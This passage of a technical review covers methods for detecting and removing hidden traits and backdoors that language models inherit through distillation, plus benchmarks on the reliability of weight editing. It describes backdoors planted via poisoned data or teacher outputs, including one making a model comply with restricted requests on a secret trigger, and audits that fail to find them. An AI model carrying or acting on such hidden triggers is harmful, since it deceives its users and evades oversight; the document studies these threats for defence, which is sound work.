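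If 1% of models have the trait, at least half of the probe's alarms will be true only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1% of clean models. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the probe on about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. Studies of whole models are much smaller. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* covers 14 model configurations and does not estimate an error rate for models in general. Even if a probe raised no false alarms on 14 clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19% at the same confidence level.

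## Finding an unknown trait by comparing weight updates

The Activation Difference Lens can find a trait that nobody has named, but it works badly when the fine-tuning data are varied. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a method that depends on variety instead, called STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles). A teacher suspected of carrying a trait writes several datasets for unrelated tasks, and each dataset trains a separate student copied from the same base model. The students learn different skills, but if the teacher has a trait, they should all inherit it. STIFLE estimates the trait from what the students' weight updates have in common.

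### Dividing the mean by the variance

Write the weight update of student $j$ as one long vector $\Delta_j$. For any direction $v$ in the space of weights, the coefficient $c_j(v)=\Delta_j\cdot v$ measures how far training moved student $j$ along $v$. Let $\bar c(v)$ be the mean of this coefficient over the $m$ students and $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ its variance. Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction as

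$$\rho(v)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar c(v)^2}.$$

A trait that the teacher brings to everything it writes should have a low inconsistency. A skill should have a high one, since a coding dataset and a set of news summaries train different abilities. The estimate of the trait direction combines the mean update $\bar\Delta$ with the scatter matrix $S$, which records how the updates vary around their mean:

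$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert},\qquad S=\frac1m\sum_{j}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^{\top}.$$

To see what the inverse does, note that $v^{\top}\bar\Delta=\bar c(v)$ and $v^{\top}Sv=\mathrm{Var}(v)$, while $v^{\top}Sw$ is the covariance between the coefficients of $v$ and $w$. Suppose the trait direction $u$ and a capability direction $w$ have zero covariance, and write $S^{-1}\bar\Delta=\beta u+\gamma w$. Multiplying by $u^{\top}S$ gives $\bar c(u)=\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$, and the same step works for $w$, so

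$$\beta=\frac{\bar c(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\bar c(w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)} .$$

Each direction counts in proportion to its mean divided by its variance. A large capability that varies between datasets therefore counts for little.

The proof needs three assumptions. The trait must be present in every update with the same sign, and must be much more consistent than any capability. Its strength must not vary with the strength of the capabilities across datasets, which is reasonable if the tasks don't require the trait. Effects specific to a single task must cancel out in the average. The proof also allows for at most $m-2$ independent capability directions, so with nine datasets it allows at most seven.

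If the trait's inconsistency is at most $\rho_{\text{trait}}$ and every capability's is at least $\rho_{\text{cap}}$, Egan and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert \hat u-(\hat u\cdot u)\,u\rVert^2\le\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{cap}}}\right)^{2}+O(\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data depart from the second and third assumptions. The left side is the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait. With a trait ten times as consistent as any capability, this share is about 1% at most. The bound covers the case where capability makes up at least as much of the mean update as the trait does. If the trait were much larger, the plain average would already point mostly at it.

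### A worked example

Take three datasets and two perpendicular directions, one for the trait and one for a capability:

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Capability | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two sets of coefficients are uncorrelated. Their deviations from the mean are $(0, 0.1, -0.1)$ and $(2,-1,-1)$, and the products of these add up to zero.

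In the plain average, the capability component is four times as large as the trait component, so removing that direction would remove mostly capability. Dividing by the variance changes the ratio to 150 to 2 in favour of the trait. Less than 0.02% of the estimate's squared length then lies outside the trait direction, well below the theorem's bound of 0.28% for these numbers.

### Nine adapters to find the trait, a tenth to test it

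Egan and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love one of nine animals and had it write data for ten tasks. Six tasks involved continuing lists of numbers, names, colours, chemical elements, minerals or musical instruments. The other four were writing code, answering two kinds of reasoning question and summarising news stories. Filters removed any reference to the animal. GPT-4.1 most often rejected Lionel and Leo from the lists of names written by the model told to love lions.

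A rank-8 adapter on the attention and feed-forward matrices was trained on each dataset. Preferences transferred in every task, but unevenly. A student trained on news summaries named the whale almost every time if its teacher loved whales, but a love of giraffes did not transfer through summaries at all.

For each test, the researchers estimated the direction from nine adapters and edited the tenth. If $\Delta$ is the tenth student's update, the edited model has the weights

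$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta-\alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u .$$

At $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha=1$ the update has no component left along $\hat u$. For owls and butterflies on five tasks, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 always removed the preference while the student kept its performance on the task. Since the direction came from other tasks, it could not have been a peculiarity of the one under test. Larger values had very different effects:

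| Removal strength $\alpha$ | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1 | The preference fades and task performance holds |
| About 1 to 5 | The preference returns and task performance drops sharply |
| About 5 to 8 | The model no longer answers in one word, and mentions the animal even when asked for its least favourite animal or the capital of France |
| Above about 8 | The output is incoherent |

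The preference probably returns because of how an adapter stores its change. Beyond $\alpha=1$ the edit reverses the component along $\hat u$, which might be expected to produce an aversion. However, the researchers' vectors have about 20 million entries, which matches the adapters' two factors $A$ and $B$ rather than the products $BA$, which would have about 6.5 billion. If the edit multiplies the trait's part of both factors by $1-\alpha$, it multiplies that part of the product by $(1-\alpha)^2$. This is zero at $\alpha=1$ and positive on either side, so the trait would be back at full strength at $\alpha=2$.

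Egan and colleagues use this to identify the trait. An inspector raises $\alpha$ until the animal appears in answers to unrelated questions, and doesn't need to know beforehand that the trait concerns animals.

The experiment lacks two useful comparisons. The researchers do not report how much better their direction does than shrinking the whole adapter, which would also weaken a preference, possibly before task performance suffered. They also do not report what the estimator returns for students of a neutral teacher. The estimator always returns something, and any nine updates in 20 million dimensions have exactly the same coefficient along some direction, unless one update happens to be a combination of the others.

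In practice $S$ has no inverse, so the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. As that multiple shrinks, the estimate approaches this perfectly consistent direction, whether or not a trait exists. Agreement among the nine updates is therefore not evidence of a trait, so the case for STIFLE depends on the edits to the tenth adapter and the model's output at large $\alpha$.

### Conditional traits and other hard cases

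Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers inconsistently is mostly harmless, because students will not inherit it reliably. But a trait could transfer strongly from one dataset and hardly at all from the others, and a developer might deploy the student trained on that dataset. Suppose the trait coefficients in the worked example were 1, 2 and 0. The mean would still be 1, but the variance would be 0.67, and the estimate would favour capability by 2 to 1.5.

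A backdoor poses a different problem, because a student can inherit it reliably but rarely show it. In *Beyond Owls*, one teacher answered in French after female names. Its students also did so on 20.2% of prompts with female names absent from the teacher's training, so they had learned something of the general condition. Egan and colleagues used the same unconditional instruction for every dataset and leave backdoors to future work. They conclude that no correction is needed if amplifying the direction changes nothing. This rule is risky for backdoors, because an amplified backdoor might still have no visible effect until someone supplied the trigger.

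A habit that all the datasets share may also be harmless. In another *Beyond Owls* experiment, a teacher learned to predict the output of a small random neural network, always as four whole numbers. The researchers then trained a student on unrelated text from the teacher, after filtering out all digits. The student did not learn to predict the network's output, but it gave its answers in the four-number format every time. STIFLE could return a direction for a harmless habit like this one, so someone has to interpret the direction before removing it.

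The method needs several datasets. A developer who runs the teacher can generate as many as necessary, but someone who has bought a single dataset cannot. That person could instead use the method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). It recovers an unknown trait from one dataset without training a student, although Egan and colleagues write that all existing defences require knowing the trait.

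Hu and colleagues rely on the fact that, on average, no system prompt makes the teacher's unfiltered output more probable than the prompt that produced it does. They train 128 artificial token vectors, placed where the system prompt would go, to make the base model predict the data well. They then ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the preferred animal. The method also worked on data from which students did not learn the preference. However, the theory assumes that the teacher had a system prompt, and a teacher whose weights were changed instead may have no prompt to recover.

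STIFLE also edits more than the feed-forward layers, because its direction covers all the adapted matrices, including those in attention. It removes part of the fine-tuning update instead of stopping a layer from writing along some direction, so it preserves whatever the base model already used that direction for. An editor can use STIFLE without knowing where the trait is stored, but this leaves the feed-forward proposal untested. A direct test would be to apply only the feed-forward part of $\hat u$ and measure how much of the preference remained.

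Finally, the method finds the direction without labels, but setting the strength of the edit, $\alpha$, requires a behavioural test. Once amplification has revealed the trait, the editor has to write this test and choose the smallest $\alpha$ at which it no longer detects the trait. The edit may leave behind any part of the trait that the test does not cover.

### Predicting transfer before training

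STIFLE needs trained students. Madl examined whether an auditor could predict transfer before training one, using a measure called coverage. If $d_0$ is the student's first training step and $\Delta_T$ the difference between the teacher's weights and the common starting point, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{d_0\cdot\Delta_T}{\lVert d_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_T\rVert}.$$

The algebra of subliminal learning implies that the first step cannot point away from the teacher. Coverage measures how closely that step points towards the teacher.

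Madl first tested it on a small image network. A teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. A student with the same initial weights learned only to copy some extra outputs of the teacher on random noise, yet it could then classify digits too. Its accuracy varied with the kind of noise, and across 54 kinds, the rank correlation between coverage and accuracy was about 0.95. Madl had expected high-frequency noise to transfer little, but coverage predicted an accuracy of 0.815, and the student reached 0.825.

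This success raises a difficulty for STIFLE. In one series of noise types, accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.54 as coverage increased, even though the teacher stayed the same. The theory determines the sign of the student's movement towards the teacher but not its size, so datasets from one teacher may transmit a trait to very different degrees. Whether this happens with realistic text is uncertain, but the uneven animal preferences suggest that it might.

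Coverage was much less useful for language models. It predicted which single-word preferences would transfer in Pythia-1B (AUROC 0.94), but did no better than chance in Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.49). Even in the Pythia family, it did not measure what caused transfer. When Madl used a student from a separately trained base model, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, but the preference still transferred in full.

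An audit after training worked well for these preferences. Madl compared each student's next-token probabilities with those of students without a trait to find the tokens whose probabilities had risen most. The preferred word was among the top five for all 32 students tested in each of two model families. The auditor can then edit that word's row in the output matrix, so the procedure works without knowing the trait in advance.

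The same scan flagged a sycophantic student as unusual but found no word whose removal changed its behaviour. Madl also transferred a backdoor that made a model comply with restricted requests if the prompt contained a secret trigger. The student acquired it almost intact, and none of the audits revealed the conditional rule.

In both cases the training prompts kept the user's claims or the triggers, and the loss excluded only the telltale answer words. Transfer through unrelated data would probably be harder. Madl concludes that controlling the teacher and the training data protects against such behaviours better than inspecting the finished model. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, so it is unknown whether STIFLE would find the traits these audits missed.

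### Reading a weight change as words

Vocabulary projection can sometimes reveal a trait's name directly from a weight update. It extends the logit lens from the residual stream to other vectors, including weights, by multiplying them by the model's output matrix. The method assumes that this matrix can serve as a "universal decoder", in the words of the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). It lists the tokens that one neuron promotes when applied to a column of a down-projection, and the tokens that fine-tuning promoted when applied to the main output direction of an adapter.

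The premise holds better in some layers than in others. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests its method on layers 18 and 22 of a Llama model because the residual stream is most aligned with the output matrix in the middle and late layers. This could be a problem for inherited preferences, since Nief and colleagues found the low-rank signature of those preferences in early layers.

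Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, avoid relying on the output matrix. For each candidate word $w$, they run short phrases such as "This is a cat" through the base model and compute a unit vector $\hat\tau_w$ for the word at each layer. Their "weight lens" then scores the word by

$$s(w)=\sum_{m}\lVert\hat\tau_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m\rVert^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over the attention and feed-forward matrices that write to the residual stream in layers 24 to 32 of the 36-layer model. Each term is the squared size of what a projection edit along $\hat\tau_w$ would remove from that matrix's update. A high score therefore gives an editor both a name for the trait and a direction to try.

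Amjith and colleagues trained students of Qwen3-VL-8B on number sequences from teachers that favoured one of three animals or three colours. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The misses were close, with "kitten" ahead of "cat" and "turquoise" ahead of "teal". The lens also outperformed asking the students about their favourites. Among 30 animal or colour names, it ranked the right one first for 25 students, compared with at most 17 using the change in the students' answer probabilities. With scores standardised against ten neutral students, the lens separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly.

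The lens needs only one student and its base model, while STIFLE needs several students. However, the lens can find only traits that a word or short phrase can name. It also worked less well when the teacher's trait was hatred of an animal or colour. The top words for these teachers' students were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful", and the trait's median rank was 1,033. When the researchers used all the layers and removed the direction of each top word before looking for the next, they found the trait for 10 of 19 such students.

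*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised learning to train an adapter on examples of weight changes with known effects. A fine-tuned model given this adapter describes how fine-tuning changed it. This gives fuller descriptions than a ranked list of words, but it requires labelled examples.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) used vocabulary projection to look for a conditional behaviour. Bulut fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M to write code for web requests. Some had a backdoor that changed the ending of the web address from ".test" to ".invalid" if the prompt contained a secret phrase. A script fed the vector for "test" through the last feed-forward layer before and after fine-tuning and projected the difference onto the vocabulary, where "invalid" stood out. It did the same for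 other tokens and added a table of the main directions of change in all layers. GPT-6 Astra then read the resulting page, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. At these rates, if 1% of models had such a backdoor, about 28% of the flagged models would have one. The page showed what the backdoor did but not what triggered it. A simple script that searched the page for suspicious words did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. These backdoors came from poisoned examples that displayed the behaviour openly, so they are probably easier to identify than a trait inherited through unrelated data.

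The method found none of 48 backdoors trained with LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last feed-forward layer did not change and the table based on it was empty. Bulut got better results by running the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers and listing the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Even without the trigger, the backdoor had raised the probability of "invalid". From these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 46 of the 47 other backdoored models.

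## Benchmark results on the reliability of fact editing

Editing a trait after finding it requires changing the model's weights without breaking the model. Most of the evidence on that step comes from editing facts, the task that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit were designed for. Published success rates are often above 95%, but they fall sharply when the edited model answers questions as it would for a user, and again after thousands of successive edits.

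### Letting the edited model write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues' *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) used editing to correct real mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and kept those that a model got wrong. They edited in the right answer to one question at a time, always starting from the original model, and asked the question again. With Llama 2 7B Chat, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

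Little of this gap is due to harder questions. When Yang and colleagues kept the established benchmarks and changed only the test procedure, the average success rate across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

In the usual procedure, the tester asks the bare question in the same words that the editor used. The tester then uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token of the answer after receiving the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written something else. If the edited model gets the first token of a four-token answer wrong, a user would probably receive a wrong answer. In the test, the model may still score 75%, because it receives the correct first token and can then get the other three right. The tester also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model would have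 written next.

For a more realistic test, the researchers put a task instruction before the question, let the model continue from its own tokens until it stopped, and had another language model judge the whole answer. They measured the effect of each change on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 of their questions. Each row in this table adds one change to the rows above it. FT-M is based on fine-tuning.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
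|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The last change lowered scores the most, by 17 to 23 percentage points. When no instruction preceded the question, it lowered ROME's score by 48 points. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen but then kept repeating the name. Another gave the intended answer "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". Such failures come from the way the edit makes the model produce the fact. ROME's objective, for example, rewards the new object but has no term for the text that should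 follow it.

Success rates also varied widely around the 38.5% average. Two of the six methods, GRACE and WISE, store their edits in extra parameters and succeeded only 1.2% and 21.6% of the time. ROME and MEMIT, which change feed-forward weights, scored between 55% and 69% across the three models, and between 41% and 57% on rephrased questions. A single feed-forward edit therefore works more than half the time, but its success rate is much lower than the published scores.

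### A thousand edits in sequence

A developer who maintains a model would edit it repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time to the same model and then tested all the edits, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on 0.2% or less. FT-M did best, averaging 40.5%. Locality, measured on unrelated questions, averaged 21% across all the methods, so most of the models had lost much more than the edited facts.

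MEMIT did better when it computed all 1,000 changes together, but no method scored above 30% when editing in batches. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave MEMIT five batches of 20 facts and retested the earlier batches after each new one. New edits damaged the old ones, and each batch was also less successful than the one before.

In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods, again letting the models write their own answers. They edited three ordinary chat models and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They also tested portability, meaning whether an edited model can use the new fact when the subject is called by another name, when the question reverses the fact, or when the fact is one step in a longer inference.

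Most of the methods that change parameters did poorly on portability, and the edited models largely lost the ability to combine several facts. Performance fell sharply as edits accumulated, and the models also tended to lose basic reasoning ability. A much simpler method, which stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant one to the prompt when a question arrives, did better in every setting.

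This alternative is of limited use against a hidden trait. The system can tell which note to retrieve from a question about the Eiffel Tower, but it can't tell from a request for a bedtime story that the model might include an owl. A standing instruction to avoid owls would cover every prompt, but someone would first have to discover the model's preference for owls, and the instruction would not remove it from the weights.

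### AlphaEdit at up to 10,000 edits

AlphaEdit's projection is meant to prevent this kind of cumulative damage. Suresh and Hariharan ran its published code on the three models from the original paper, made 2,000 edits to each, and reproduced the main results. On CounterFact, efficacy was 99% or higher and generalisation 93% or higher for all three. They then continued to 10,000 edits and added a fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B:

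| Model | Efficacy before editing | After 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Locality before editing | Locality after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% | 89.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 87.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 78.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% | 83.4% | 62.2% |

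A model that ranked CounterFact's old and new objects at random would score about 50% on efficacy, generalisation and locality. After 5,000 edits, all four models scored within four points of 50% on all three, so by this measure their rankings were close to random.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions in which AlphaEdit can write. That would fit the mathematics, because the number of free directions is fixed and every round of editing adds keys to protect. But it does not explain why GPT-J's efficacy rose again to 97.8% after another 5,000 edits, and they leave open whether that recovery is real or an artefact of the test.

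The models' general ability also declined at different rates. On MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, Llama 3 8B fell from an F1 score of about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of all true positives that it finds.) On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, the same model fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL did not collapse. Llama 3 8B lost the most partly because it started with higher scores on most tasks.

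XSTest, one of the added benchmarks, measures something closer to a disposition. It tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B's score dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none concerned safety. Anyone editing a model to remove a trait would need to make the same check, because improving one disposition could damage another.

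The reproduction supports the original claim within its original range. AlphaEdit makes a few thousand edits with high scores and avoids the abrupt collapse seen with ROME and MEMIT, but its protection has limits. Results also vary by model. Qwen2.5 3B reached 99.8% efficacy after 2,000 edits, while Gemma 2 2B reached only 45.3% and Phi-3 48.9%. The Phi-3 result may not reflect AlphaEdit's performance, because even before editing, the model was almost as likely to answer "Berlin" as "Paris" in the test. This is implausible for a competent model and suggests a fault in the setup.

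Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text. They traced part of the problem to the code that generates text, but the incoherence remained after they replaced that code, and they could not tell whether the editing or another bug caused it. The efficacy scores, which compare probabilities, were close to 100% in the same experiments, so they did not reveal that the output was unusable.

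### Editors built for long sequences

StableEdit, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, aims at far longer sequences. It still changes existing weights, typically a down-projection. For each fact, it records the key $k$ and the gradient $g$, which gives the direction in which a change to the layer's output would most increase the error on the new fact. It then standardises the gradient using a mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ that it updates throughout the sequence:

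$$\tilde g=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(g-\hat\mu).$$

The targets for the new facts are negative multiples of these standardised gradients. Stacking the keys of one batch in $K$ and the targets in $V$, the editor finds the update $\Delta$ that minimises $\lVert\Delta K-V\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which is

$$\Delta=VK^{\top}(KK^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

This update resembles MEMIT's, with $\lambda I$ in place of the matrix that summarises the old keys, so the formula has no term representing the knowledge to protect. The method protects that knowledge by keeping the updates small and making them point in different directions.

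Subtracting the mean helps because it removes most of the small part that all the updates share, which would otherwise dominate their sum as updates accumulate. Suppose each of 20,000 updates has a part of length 1 in a random direction and a part of length 0.1 in a shared direction. The random parts largely cancel, so their sum has a length of about 141, the square root of 20,000. The shared parts add up to a length of 2,000.

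The running statistics also become more accurate as edits accumulate, and Ma and colleagues found that edits work better when other edits have come before them. StableEdit therefore starts with some warm-up edits. Removing the standardisation entirely lowered efficacy on one benchmark from 78.9% to 39.1%. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, so the updates had probably become too small to have any effect, though the researchers describe the drop as a collapse.

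Ma and colleagues ran the method for up to 2 million edits. After 500,000 edits drawn from changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts, it gave these results, with the unedited model's scores in brackets:

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.5% (39.1%) | 67.8% (38.2%) | 56.5% (41.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% (24.9%) | 66.9% (35.5%) | 53.8% (38.9%) |
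| GPT-J | 71.5% (30.0%) | 65.0% (29.1%) | 52.8% (32.6%) |

Locality improved in all three models, which is strange because it measures what edits should leave unchanged. The edits may have taught the models something general, such as how to phrase answers to this kind of question. That is useful here, but it means the edits changed the models' behaviour well beyond the edited facts.

The same paper shows that an editor's success can depend greatly on the model and the data. After about 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 86.1% on zsRE, but only 6.4% on FEVER, a collection of claims to verify. On Mistral 7B, it scored zero on all four benchmarks.

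Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, took the opposite approach in September 2026 and left the existing weights alone. ALOE adds a component to one down-projection $W$, so that the layer's output for an input $h$ becomes

$$Wh+\sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i .$$

Each edit $i$ has a direction $u_i$ to write and a gate $g_i$ that opens only if $h$ points closely enough in a learned direction. In effect, each edit adds one neuron to the layer. The gates are trained with rephrasings of the edited question as positive examples and other questions about the same subject as negative ones.

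The evaluation used exact match on text the model generated. Over sequences of 839 to 1,301 edits on three models, efficacy was between 95.5% and 99.9% and locality between 98.1% and 100%, but generalisation was only between 21.7% and 47.2%. Generalisation was lower because the gates opened much less for rephrased questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average gate opened to 0.86 for the original question and 0.06 for a rephrasing, and when a gate stays shut, the model behaves as it did before the edit. On the same model, AlphaEdit had higher generalisation, at 80% to 90%, but its locality was only 33% to 58%.

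Methods that store facts outside the feed-forward layers score highest on long sequences of edits. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim added an external edit layer to a purpose-built model. After 10,000 edits, the model correctly answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases, and 98.2% of its unrelated answers were unchanged. Like ALOE's gates, such a layer can add a correct answer but does not remove anything from the original weights.

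### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually makes others false. If a footballer moves to a new club, the league and home stadium may change too, while the player's nationality stays the same. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. An edit can fail by not updating the related facts or by changing facts that should have stayed the same.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both in GPT-J with five editors:

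| Editor | Related facts correctly updated | Facts wrongly disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, the edits broke nearly two thirds of the nearby facts they should have left unchanged. Yang and colleagues found few side effects from single edits, but they tested locality on unrelated questions, such as when a London clock tower was built. The overlap formula predicts this contrast, because questions about the same subject produce similar keys.

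Huang and colleagues also found that disturbance was more common when the keys of the facts to preserve were close to each other or to the edited key. Their method plans the targets for a group of related facts together and skips an edit if the plan seems unlikely to work. It improved both propagation and preservation by at least 7%.

Both failures matter when editing a trait. More than a third of the facts that follow logically from an edited fact did not change as they should. A model's favourite animal is more loosely connected to its choice of story, so there is less reason to expect that changing its answer to a question about favourite animals would also remove a preference for owls from its stories and examples.

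### A language model that edits another model's weights

All the editors so far use a formula or an optimiser to choose the new weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 research blog post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had a language model choose them instead. In their largest experiment, they gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, and asked it to improve that model's mathematics without training. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

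The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, which its developers had warned about in the documentation. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra traced the loops to one direction written by the feed-forward layers of two blocks and subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) locates those weights in 64 columns of the down-projection in each of layers 15 and 19. Each column belongs to one neuron, so this was close to a projection edit restricted to 64 neurons per layer.

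The share of answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, which explains most of the improvement. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that the model had never been bad at mathematics itself, and that a skilled human researcher could have made the same repair. In a control experiment that supports the first point, GPT-6 Astra could raise the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. An audit reported in Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) found that changing the configuration, without any edit, also recovered much of the performance.

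The result may also depend on luck, because Takehi and colleagues made only one attempt at each limit on how many times GPT-6 Astra could run the small model to test its edits. The best result came with 50 runs. With 25, accuracy on MATH-500 reached only 14.1%. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding.

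Search cannot explain every case. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes another experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled. The model changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Maier notes that the model had no tools for this task, so it could not have tested several edits.

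Takehi and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to tell which of two models was sycophantic, a task closer to finding a hidden trait. It failed in all four attempts when given only the weights. When it was allowed to see attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked correctly for all three pairs, which would happen by guessing one time in eight.

### From facts to traits

The fact-editing benchmarks show that a computed change to a feed-forward layer can alter what a model writes, and that damage grows with the number of edits. Removing a trait would therefore risk the collapse seen after thousands of edits if it meant correcting thousands of separate associations, but not necessarily if the trait lies along a single direction, because a projection needs only one edit per matrix.

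The benchmarks count a fact edit as successful when the model gives the new answer, so they cannot show whether the edit removed the old answer from the weights. An edit that changed a student model's answer about its favourite animal from owl to cat would be a complete success by this measure, even if owls still appeared in the model's stories.

Showing that a trait is absent also takes more testing than showing that a new answer has appeared. If an edited model never mentions owls in 1,000 replies, the true rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This result puts no limit on the rate for other kinds of prompt or under a different system prompt.

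The repair of the looping model comes closest of these results to editing a trait, because it changed a habit rather than a fact. But the developers already knew about the habit, and anyone could measure it by counting unfinished answers. A good score after the edit also doesn't reveal what else the edit did. For example, Mendoza-Smith edited the same small set of weights and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, but the edit also made the model produce a fixed phrase whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt.

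## Tests of what remains inside an edited model

Researchers test whether an edited model still holds the old answer by trying to recover it. They have done this by deleting part of the edited layer, by changing the prompt, and by undoing the edit without access to the original model. Each approach has often recovered the old answer, which suggests that current editing methods mostly suppress old facts instead of removing them.

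### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same small set of weights. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits with statements from CounterFact, then trained a single mask on all the edited copies of the layer. A mask is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the down-projection. If $\hat W$ is an edited matrix and $K$ the mask, the model under test uses

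$$\hat W\odot K ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. A zero deletes a weight completely, including the value it had before the edit.

Training rewarded the mask for making the old answer at least $e^3\approx 20$ times as probable as the new one, for deleting no more than 10% of the weights, and for keeping the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts together and masked only the last edited layer. Each combination of editor and model had its own mask. The table shows how often the old answer became more probable than the new one, and how often the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's:

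| Editor and model | Weights deleted from the layer | Old answer preferred, training edits | Old answer preferred, unseen edits | Same top prediction, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
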